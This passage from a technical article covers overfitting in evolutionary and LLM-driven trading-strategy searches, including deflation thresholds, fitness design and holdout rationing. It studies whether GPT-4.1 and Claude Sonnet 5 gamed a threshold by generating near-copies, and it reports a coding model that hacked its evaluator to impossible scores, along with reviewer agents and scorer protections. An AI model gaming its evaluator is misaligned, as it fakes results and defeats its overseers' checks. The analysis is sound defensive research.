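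The second change keeps the threshold from falling by always using the highest value calculated so far. The search can then no longer lower the threshold by adding average candidates, but an extreme score can raise it permanently. Suppose the scores of 20 strategies have a standard deviation of 0.48 and the next strategy scores 3 points below their average, perhaps because it trades far too often. The threshold jumps from 0.91 to 1.55. Under the ordinary formula, later trials would gradually lower it, but under this rule it stays at 1.55 or higher.

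This leaves a smaller incentive in place. Once a search has a leader above the threshold, testing a bold new idea may raise the threshold permanently and cause the leader to fail the final check. A near-copy of an average strategy carries no such risk, so filling the remaining trials with copies protects the leader. Gençay regards the problem as limited, because copies use up trials and cannot produce a new best score, but the threshold still rewards a search for not exploring.

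He rejects another possible defence, replacing N with an effective number of trials calculated from the correlations between strategies. Copies would lower that number as well as the spread, so both parts of the threshold would fall. When every trial counts at full weight, each copy at least raises the part of the threshold that depends on N.

### One approval in 37 searches

The November study ran 53 searches, nearly all with a budget of about 100 trials. In 37 of them, a strategy had to beat the threshold, and 36 of those searches approved nothing. The other 16 had no threshold, and all of them reported a strategy. Gençay then calculated a 95 percent interval for the held-out Sharpe ratio of each search's selected strategy, and every interval included zero.

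The table shows the four direct comparisons, which account for 16 of the 37 searches with a threshold. The other 21 varied the stopping rule or the information given to the model. If a search ended with no approved strategy, the table uses the last strategy that had passed when first scored. If there was none, it uses the strategy the search started from.

| Data and model | Median held-out ratio, no threshold | Median held-out ratio, with threshold | Approved with threshold |
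|---|---|---|---|
| American stocks, GPT-4.1 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 1 of 5 |
| American stocks, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0 of 5 |
| 39 funds, GPT-4.1 | −0.13 | 0.05 | 0 of 3 |
| Stocks with company accounts, GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 of 3 |

Gençay concludes that the threshold changed what the searches reported but not what they found. The one approved strategy had a held-out ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. He takes the approval as a sign that the threshold can discriminate, because the strategy came from the search with the strongest record on past data, but a single approval is weak evidence for that.

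The threshold seems to have been stricter in practice than its formula suggests. At the 43 percent chance of a lucky pass given earlier, we would expect about 16 of 37 searches through independent, worthless strategies to produce a pass. The November rule is more lenient than August's 0.95 standard. The earlier winner would have passed under the November rule, with a score of 1.69 against a threshold of 1.21.

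Two features of the searches may explain why so few candidates were approved. The formula assumes that a worthless strategy scores zero on average, but trading costs tend to push its score below zero. The candidates were also closely related. By one measure, 100 trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns, and by the measure Gençay used to recalculate the threshold, 10 to 32. Using the second measure would have lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36. The threshold may have been too high by less than that, because such measures can understate how much luck a set of related candidates contains, as the earlier example of 1,000 correlated scores showed.

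The searches reused the same prices and starting strategies, and Claude Sonnet 5 often selected the same strategy in different runs, so the searches did not provide 37 separate pieces of evidence.

A strict threshold can save money by ending searches early. In three searches, the system stopped once the threshold had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 trials, cost about $0.10 each instead of $1.80, and also approved nothing. But a search that stops this early will miss any good strategy that would have appeared at trial 50, and this study cannot show how often that would happen.

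### Did the models game the threshold?

The derivation shows that a search could lower the threshold by adding copies. To measure the effect, Gençay took the recorded scores of twelve earlier searches and inserted 30 near-average strategies after trial 30. A script did this without a language model.

The unprotected threshold fell every time, by a median of 0.18. With the variance floor the median fall was 0.05, and the threshold that never falls did not move. The direction was almost certain in advance because the computer only applied the formula, so the effect on decisions is the more useful finding. After the insertion, a strategy passed the unprotected threshold in four of the twelve sequences, and in one under each defence.

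What the models did of their own accord is much less clear. Gençay counted a candidate as a near-copy if its returns had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an earlier one. He compared searches in which GPT-4.1 saw only its raw scores with others in which it also saw the threshold:

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Can the threshold fall? | Median share of near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Yes | 65% |
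| Raw scores and threshold | Yes | 69% |
| Raw scores and threshold | No | 64% |

We would expect this pattern if the model made copies because they help, and Gençay had predicted that any effect would depend on whether the threshold could fall. But each row is based on three searches. Even if every candidate were an independent draw, a difference of 4 percentage points would be about one standard error. The difference also nearly disappears when the cutoff for near-copies is a correlation of 0.90 or 0.99. Gençay calls this his weakest result.

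The searches with no threshold are a better comparison, because near-copies offered no advantage there. Even so, 62 percent of GPT-4.1's candidates and 43 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's were near-copies. Both models seem prone to repetition, and the study gives no good evidence that either was trying to lower the threshold.

The formula uses only the scores, so a model that repeats itself out of habit shrinks their spread just as much as one that does so to get a strategy approved. The defences are therefore worth having even if no model ever learns that repetition helps with approval.

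### What four years of held-out data can show

Every held-out interval included zero, but for the stock searches that would be likely even if some strategies had moderate skill. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over four years is about 0.5, so a strategy needs a held-out ratio of nearly 1 for its 95 percent interval to exclude zero. The table gives the chance that the interval excludes zero for a given true ratio, assuming roughly normal errors.

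| True Sharpe ratio | Chance of excluding zero, four years | Chance, nine years | Years needed for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 15% | 87 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 44% | 22 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 85% | 8 |
| 1.5 | 85% | 99% | 3.5 |

This chance is the power of the test, and López de Prado and colleagues list ignoring it as one of five errors. A fund tracking the S&P 500 had a ratio of 0.67 in the same four years, so it would have failed too. On the 39-fund data, where Gençay held out nine years, the same fund had a ratio of 0.85 and an interval from 0.24 to 1.53. He offers this as proof that something can pass his tests, but nobody had to search for the index fund, and its return came from a rising market, so its success doesn't show that a skilful strategy would pass.

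A rising market can also make a strategy with no skill look good. In the same nine years, a portfolio with random weights gained 23 percent and had a ratio of 0.55, with an interval from −0.06 to 1.18. A well-known strategy of buying assets that have recently risen had a lower ratio, 0.49.

Some of the rejected strategies might therefore be good. In the August study, five repeated searches, each with 18 trials, ended with strategies of the same type. All five made money on held-out data, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the deflated Sharpe test. Because the five strategies were similar, they count as little more than one result, and a ratio of 0.65 over four years is only 1.3 standard errors above zero. These data are not enough to tell whether the profits came from skill, luck or the general rise in stocks.

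A large drop in performance on a short test is also ambiguous. In the system Zhang describes, a language model proposed selling insurance against falls in a fund of large Nasdaq stocks. The strategy had Sharpe ratios of 2.94 and 3.34 on two sets of search data, but only 0.26 on held-out data that Zhang's rules allowed the system to use once. The held-out test lasted six months, so the standard error of its Sharpe ratio is about 1.4. Zhang was right to reject the strategy under the conditions fixed beforehand, but the result is still compatible with a true ratio of 2.

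Gençay planted a leak in the August study, but he did not plant a strategy with modest, genuine skill in either that study or the November one to see how often it would pass. A rough calculation suggests that most such strategies would fail. After 102 trials, the variance floor keeps the threshold at 0.88 or above. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would score above 0.88 on five years of search data only about 27 percent of the time, and the actual threshold was usually higher than that. Bailey and colleagues ran this kind of check on their own statistic by adding a real monthly pattern to random prices.

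Both studies used one researcher's system, two language models and daily prices, with three to five runs for most comparisons. Gençay fixed the rules of the November study before running it and published records that let others recompute every decision, so the counts are easy to check. Tests on other search systems would be needed to show whether the results hold more widely.

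## Writing a fitness function that is harder to satisfy without predicting

Gençay raised the score that a strategy needed, but the score was still a Sharpe ratio. Maximising a backtest's Sharpe ratio can reward things other than prediction, the result depends on the simulator being accurate, and much of the ranking is due to luck. A designer can partly fix each fault, but most fixes create some new way to score well without predicting, and strict ones also reject formulas that work.

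### Removing the market's own return

A rule that mostly owns stocks earns a high Sharpe ratio in a rising market. More data would not fix this, because the fault is in the measure. The usual fix is to subtract a benchmark's daily return from the rule's and score the difference, much as a relative error measure compares a price forecast with the last price.

In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang reports about two dozen research campaigns, and in several of them gains from a rising market looked like predictive skill. One campaign tested 232 simple daily rules on eight exchange-traded funds. Four rules met every requirement on the search data. All four used the same input, but some bought after a twenty-day fall and others after a twenty-day rise. A buying condition is useless if its opposite works just as well, and these rules had made money by owning funds while prices rose. Zhang took three of them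 to validation, where all three failed. Zhang now compares each buying condition with its opposite.

The market's return can also hide real skill. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, planted known signals among artificial strategies and tested whether a set of acceptance rules would find them. The market's return had a daily standard deviation of 2.1 percent, and each strategy's own part of the return had one of only 0.7 percent. The combined return varied about three times as much as the strategy's own part, so a signal four standard errors above zero appeared to be only 1.3 above. Until Zheng subtracted the market's return, the rules rejected every candidate, including the real signals.

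Subtracting the market's return still lets a rule score well without predicting. Suppose a rule borrows at the riskless rate to hold one and a half times the market. Its return minus the market's is half of the market's return above the riskless rate. That difference has the same Sharpe ratio as the market, 0.45 in the earlier S&P 500 example, though the rule forecasts nothing. Regressing the rule's returns on the market's removes this advantage. When Zhang did this for an overnight trade in index options with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27 in validation, the index's own move accounted for 56 percent of the payoff. A regression on the market alone does not remove the gains from favouring small companies or selling insurance.

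The fitness function should also account for trading costs. Zhang's system requires candidates to make a profit at both the assumed costs and higher ones. It began reporting break-even costs after two candidates failed at twice the assumed cost, which nobody had measured.

### Charging for complexity

Seshadri's penalty for deep trees and MadEvolve's limit on constants address the shortage of data by leaving the search fewer formulas that could match chance patterns.

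With the four inputs and four operations of the running example, a search can build 2,116 formulas that use up to three inputs, counting repeats, and about 1.4 quadrillion that use up to ten. By the √(2 ln N) rule, the highest Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone over five years is at most 1.75 for the short formulas and 3.73 for the long ones. The real maximum is lower in both cases, because many formulas are equivalent and a search scores only some of them.

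Size is an imperfect guide to overfitting, though. Gonçalves and Silva (2013), in *Balancing Learning and Overfitting in Genetic Programming with Interleaved Sampling*, cite earlier work in which programs kept short still overfitted while very long ones did well on new data. A short formula can also contain a complex constant. The sixty monthly buy-or-sell switches from the random-walk example fit into a single 19-digit number, and a penalty based on node count is the same for that number as for the number 2. Limiting the number of digits in each constant would help.

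Complexity penalties do not correct a wrong measure or a faulty simulator. The sorting program that always returned an empty list would have passed almost any limit on program length.

### Changing the data between generations

When a formula scores well by luck, its offspring benefit too, because the computer scores them on the same days. Gonçalves and Silva tried changing the data between generations instead. They evolved formulas that predict properties of drugs, such as toxicity, from up to 626 measurements of each molecule. Each dataset held between 131 and 359 drugs, and the search used half of them. In one version, the computer scored each generation on a single newly drawn drug. Other versions alternated between one drug and the full search data, or chose between the two at random.

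Over 30 runs, most versions predicted unseen drugs better than ordinary genetic programming on two of the three datasets. On the third, only versions that used a single drug in roughly half to three quarters of the generations did better. Using a single drug in every generation prevented overfitting there but made learning too slow. The successful versions also produced smaller formulas.

The method draws every subset from the same history, so a formula that was lucky over the whole history is also lucky in the average subset. But a formula can no longer depend on a few special observations, because many generations leave them out. Selection also becomes noisier, so it favours both lucky and skilful formulas less strongly. Azad, Medernach and Ryan (2014) proposed replacing the single-observation generations with random search, or with generations that only minimise tree size, in *Efficient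 approaches to interleaved sampling of training data for symbolic regression*. Either replacement would make sense if most of the benefit comes from weaker selection or smaller trees.

Menoita and Silva (2025), in *Evolving Financial Trading Strategies with Vectorial Genetic Programming*, adapted the idea to daily prices of Coty, Coca-Cola and a Portuguese share index. In each generation, they moved the start of the training period at random within 100 days, cut the period into three parts and usually scored the rules on one of them. On held-out data, the median result was a profit in 11 of 12 combinations of method and price series, but many individual runs lost money. They did not run the search without the changing subsets for comparison, so we cannot tell from their results whether the subsets helped.

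Menoita and Silva first used total return as their fitness function, but some rules satisfied it by never trading, since a return of zero scores higher than a loss. They then gave rules that never traded the worst possible score and multiplied any positive return by the win rate. However, a search can raise the win rate without forecasting. Penalizing rules that never trade also prevents the search from showing that no trading rule works, which may sometimes be the correct result.

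### Demanding a profit in every period

A designer can require a profit in each year so that a single good year is not enough, but this does little to exclude a model that has already won by luck.

Suppose 1,000 independent, worthless rules are tested on five years of data, and the best one scores about 3.26 standard errors above zero. Luck of this size is usually spread over the whole history. Given that total, the rule's result in each year averages 1.46 one-year standard errors above zero, with a standard deviation of 0.89, so it makes money in all five years about three times in four. A rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, chosen before anyone saw the data, does so only one time in five.

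Zheng's milder version requires a profit in at least three of four sub-periods. The same lucky winner would pass it more than 99 percent of the time. Such conditions do reject rules whose profit comes entirely from one exceptional stretch. Zheng also requires a profit after removing the five best days.

### Several measures at once

These requirements often conflict. Yu and colleagues describe six objectives for formula search: prediction, stability, variety, tradability, simplicity and reproducibility. An evolutionary search can pursue them together by keeping every candidate that no other candidate beats on every objective. This works for two or three objectives but weakens quickly as more are added. If 1,000 worthless candidates receive independent random scores, about 7 survive with two objectives and about 270 with six. A formula consisting of a single number would always survive, because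 no formula is simpler.

Adding the measures into one score lets a large component make up for a poor one, as the reward for consistency did in MadEvolve's forecasting score. Multiplying them makes this harder. Sheppert (2026), in *The GT-Score*, proposes

GT = μ × ln(z) × r² / σ_d

where z = (μ − μ_m) / (σ / √N)

Here μ is the rule's average return per trade, μ_m is the average return from holding the stock, σ is the standard deviation of the rule's returns, and N is the number of trades. r² measures how steady the returns are, and σ_d is the downside deviation, which counts only the variation from losses. The logarithm is zero when z is 1, so a rule must beat the benchmark by more than one standard error to get a positive score. Rules below that threshold and rules with fewer than 50 trades get a penalty.

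Sheppert tested it with three common trading strategies on 50 large American stocks from 2010 to 2024. For each stock, a random search tried 25 settings on four years of data, and the best went on to the next two years:

| Fitness function | Average return, four training years | Average return, next two years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-Score | 50.7% | 18.5% | 0.365 |
| Sharpe ratio | 95.2% | 17.1% | 0.180 |
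| Sortino ratio (uses downside deviation) | 99.9% | 18.6% | 0.186 |
| Profit | 100.9% | 19.0% | 0.188 |

Sheppert concludes that the GT-Score reduces overfitting by 98 percent, because its ratio of later returns to training returns is nearly twice the average of the others. But later returns were almost the same for all four fitness functions, and the ratio rose because training returns halved. A rule that earned 18.5 percent every two years would earn 40 percent in four, for a ratio of 0.46, and randomly chosen settings would come close to that. The GT-Score made training returns a better guide to later returns, which is useful, but it didn't find better rules. In a second experiment with 9,000 searches, its rules earned slightly less on test data than the others. They also traded about 50 percent more often, and the comparison left out trading costs.

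A search can satisfy the formula in several ways without predicting prices. The threshold of one standard error does not rise with the number of trials, and about one worthless rule in six passes it. A record without losses has a downside deviation of zero. Sheppert adds 0.000001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives such a record an enormous score. The rule that takes profits at 1 percent and losses at 9 percent completes 50 trades without a loss about once in 200 attempts.

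A composite score can also fail even when nothing games it. Zheng cites the MinervaScore, a robustness grade built from four validation statistics and calibrated on 359,062 backtests. The score's correlation with later results was 0.013 in a test planned in advance.

Zhang's system requires each candidate to meet several separate conditions. One is a resampling test, which draws whole weeks at random from the record 2,000 times and calculates the average profit each time. The candidate fails if the low end of these averages is below zero. Drawing whole weeks keeps together trades that the same event affected. Among the candidates that meet every condition, the system prefers the one whose weakest result is best, so an excellent result on one measure cannot make up for a bad one on another. However, these conditions are still checked on the search data, and a large enough search will find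 candidates that pass them all by luck.

### Protecting the scoring code

A better scoring formula does not help if a candidate can tamper with the calculation. AlphaEvolve and MadEvolve shield the evaluator from the candidates' code. In Zhang's system, the language model writes no code and instead fills in a form with an entry time, a condition and a type of trade, which trusted code interprets. An earlier version accepted Python programs and had to run them in a closed environment, but candidates could still do things that the evaluator did not anticipate.

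The system also rejects near-copies before they use up a trial, so a search cannot fill its record with them to lower a deflation threshold. But nobody can test an idea that the form cannot express. The trusted code may also contain errors, such as the look-ahead in Zhang's test on hourly Bitcoin contracts.

When candidates are programs, a reviewer can inspect their code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, in which a separate agent reads each scored program and removes suspected hacks from the pool of parents. In a test where the task was to place 26 circles in a square of side 1 to maximize the sum of their radii, the agent flagged 8 to 17 percent of the programs from the stronger of two language models and none from the weaker one.

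Without inspection, the stronger model's programs reached scores above ten billion. The circles cannot cover more area than the square, which limits the score to 2.88, so a simple ceiling was enough to catch the worst hacks. After the researchers discarded scores above 3, the best valid result was 2.636 without inspection and no higher with it. The weaker model did slightly worse with inspection, which used part of a fixed budget. There were only two runs per setting, and the flagged share does not measure how many subtler hacks went undetected.

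Sharpe ratios have no mathematical ceiling, but a designer can still have a person review any model whose ratio is above, say, 3. Automatically rejecting those models would be a weaker check, because the search would then favour hacks that score 2.9.

### Rationing the held-out data

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how repeated consultation turns held-out data into search data. They used 10,000 random variables and coin-flip labels. They kept a variable if its correlation with the label was at least one standard error from zero, with the same sign, in both the training data and the held-out data. About 32 percent of the variables pass in the training data by chance, and 16 percent of those also pass in the held-out data, which leaves about 500 variables with no predictive value.

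They then let 500 such variables vote on each label. Each variable looked slightly useful on the held-out data, by about 1.5 standard errors on average, and the small advantages added up. The vote was right on more than 63 percent of the held-out labels, although no method can do better than 50 percent on new labels. The analyst had used the held-out data only to check individual variables.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the held-out data:

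1. The program scores the candidate on both sets of data.
2. If the scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns only the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is empty, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, the false 63 percent accuracy disappeared. In a second experiment, where 20 variables carried real information, the method still found a good classifier. The method suits problems in which most candidates do not overfit. In a price search, nearly every leading candidate overfits, so the budget would soon run out.

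The method in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reveals even less. It announces a new score only if that score beats the best so far by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Blum and Hardt designed it for prediction contests with public rankings, where a contestant can submit random answers, keep those that score above 50 percent, and take a majority vote. With 400 random submissions on 4,000 hidden labels, the vote should appear about 57 percent correct. An evolutionary search does something similar when it recombines parents that scored well on the validation data.

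In Blum and Hardt's simulation, this attack badly distorted an ordinary ranking but hardly affected the Ladder. On 1,785 real submissions to a contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary method, so honest contestants lost little. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds, so parallel searches should share a single record.

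Both methods are sensible precautions for price data, but their guarantees don't apply because they assume independent observations, which prices are not. The guarantees are also too coarse for faint signals. Suppose a designer asks Thresholdout 100 questions about how often formulas predict the direction of a price, and wants answers within 2 percentage points. The proof would require about 35 million trading days, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's values for direct use, and their experiment worked with far less data.

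The safest limit is to look at the final data only once. Zhang's system writes a permanent receipt before it opens these data, and a crash after that still counts as the one use. The options strategy whose Sharpe ratio fell from 2.94 to 0.26 passed eight of the nine conditions on the final data. Zhang rejected it because its profit per trade had fallen by about 90 percent and it lost money in one half of the period.

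### What strict rules throw away

Zhang's campaigns mostly ended in rejection, but two results met the conditions. Stocks with a large share of trading outside exchanges did worse afterwards, and on days when the whole market crashed, the stocks that fell most tended to recover. The evidence for the recovery is weaker than it looks, because that campaign set out to test the opposite idea. A high rejection rate alone is not enough to judge whether the conditions are good, since a system that rejected everything would have an even higher rate.

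Zheng's planted signals make it possible to count the mistakes. Each run had 40 candidates, five of them real, and 322 days of search data. A plain search took the highest Sharpe ratio. The strict search took the best candidate that passed four rules, or none. The rules were the two consistency conditions, a minimum sample size, and a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. The table gives results per 100 runs, with artificial strategies built around the returns of real Chinese funds:

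| True Sharpe ratio of the real signals, above the market | Plain search: real | Plain search: false | Strict search: real | Strict search: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 81 | 19 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 2.2 | 98 | 2 | 39 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 98 | 0 |

At a true ratio of 1.3, the rules prevented almost all of the 19 false choices but gave up 74 real ones. That is worthwhile only if a false choice loses about four times as much as a real one earns. At a ratio of 2.2, it would have to lose 30 times as much. These figures favor the plain search because one candidate in eight was real. The share is probably far smaller in an evolutionary search, which would make strict rules more valuable.

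Zheng writes that the rules cut false discoveries to zero when signals are weak. But in a simpler set of artificial data, the strict search chose anything in fewer than 2 percent of runs at the weakest signal, and 40 percent of those choices were false. Zheng also compared the rules with accepting the plain search's choices at random, at the same low rate. Random acceptance should be wrong as often as the plain search, which was wrong 59 percent of the time at that signal. It happened to be wrong every time, so this comparison rests on very few choices.

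Removing the sample-size rule never changed a result in the experiments that tested this. The rule required at least (2σ/μ)² observations, which means the average had to be at least two standard errors above zero, and the deflated Sharpe ratio already set a stricter requirement.

Zhang may have lost a good strategy in this way. Selling insurance against same-day falls in the S&P 500 was profitable after costs on both the search and validation data, but when Zhang removed the market's drift, the low end of the resampled profits fell just below zero. Zhang believes the profit is real but kept to the condition and did not promote the strategy.

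### The revised objective

Suppose a designer has daily prices from 2006 to 2025 and will try 1,000 formulas. With ten years of search data, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 0.32, so the deflation threshold of 3.26 standard errors is 1.03. If the designer fixes this threshold in advance, near-copies of formulas cannot lower it. With six held-out years, the standard error is 0.41, so a final threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero is 0.67.

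With these two bars alone, about 2 percent of searches through independent worthless formulas would approve one. A formula with a true ratio of 1 would clear both bars about 36 percent of the time, and one with a true ratio of 0.6 about 4 percent. The other conditions lower all three figures. If a language model writes the formulas, the held-out period should begin after the model's training data ends. That may leave only six months, in which case the final bar would be 2.3.

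The numbers below are examples, and nobody has tested this combination. S is the annualized Sharpe ratio of daily returns, after subtracting estimated costs and the part of the returns that a regression on the market explains.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Data | Search on 2006–2015, validate on 2016–2019, hold out 2020–2025 |
| Candidates | Formulas from a fixed menu of past prices and operations, with at most 15 nodes and two-digit constants, trading one day after each signal |
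| Trials | 1,000 formulas, counting abandoned runs; refuse any whose returns have a correlation of 0.95 or more with those of an earlier one |
| Fitness | S − 0.02 × number of nodes, on all search years in even generations and on a random two-year stretch in odd ones |
| Conditions for a new leader, on all search years | S of at least 1.03, or the average best score from 20 searches on shuffled returns if that is higher; at least 200 trades; a profit at double costs and without the five best days; no profit from the opposite condition |
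| Protection | Candidates cannot change the scoring code; a separate reviewer reads every new leader and investigates any S above 3 |
| Validation | The search learns only whether a new leader beats the old one by at least one standard error of the difference; parallel runs share one record |
| Final test | Score one formula once on the held-out years and approve it if S is at least 0.67; otherwise report that the search found nothing |
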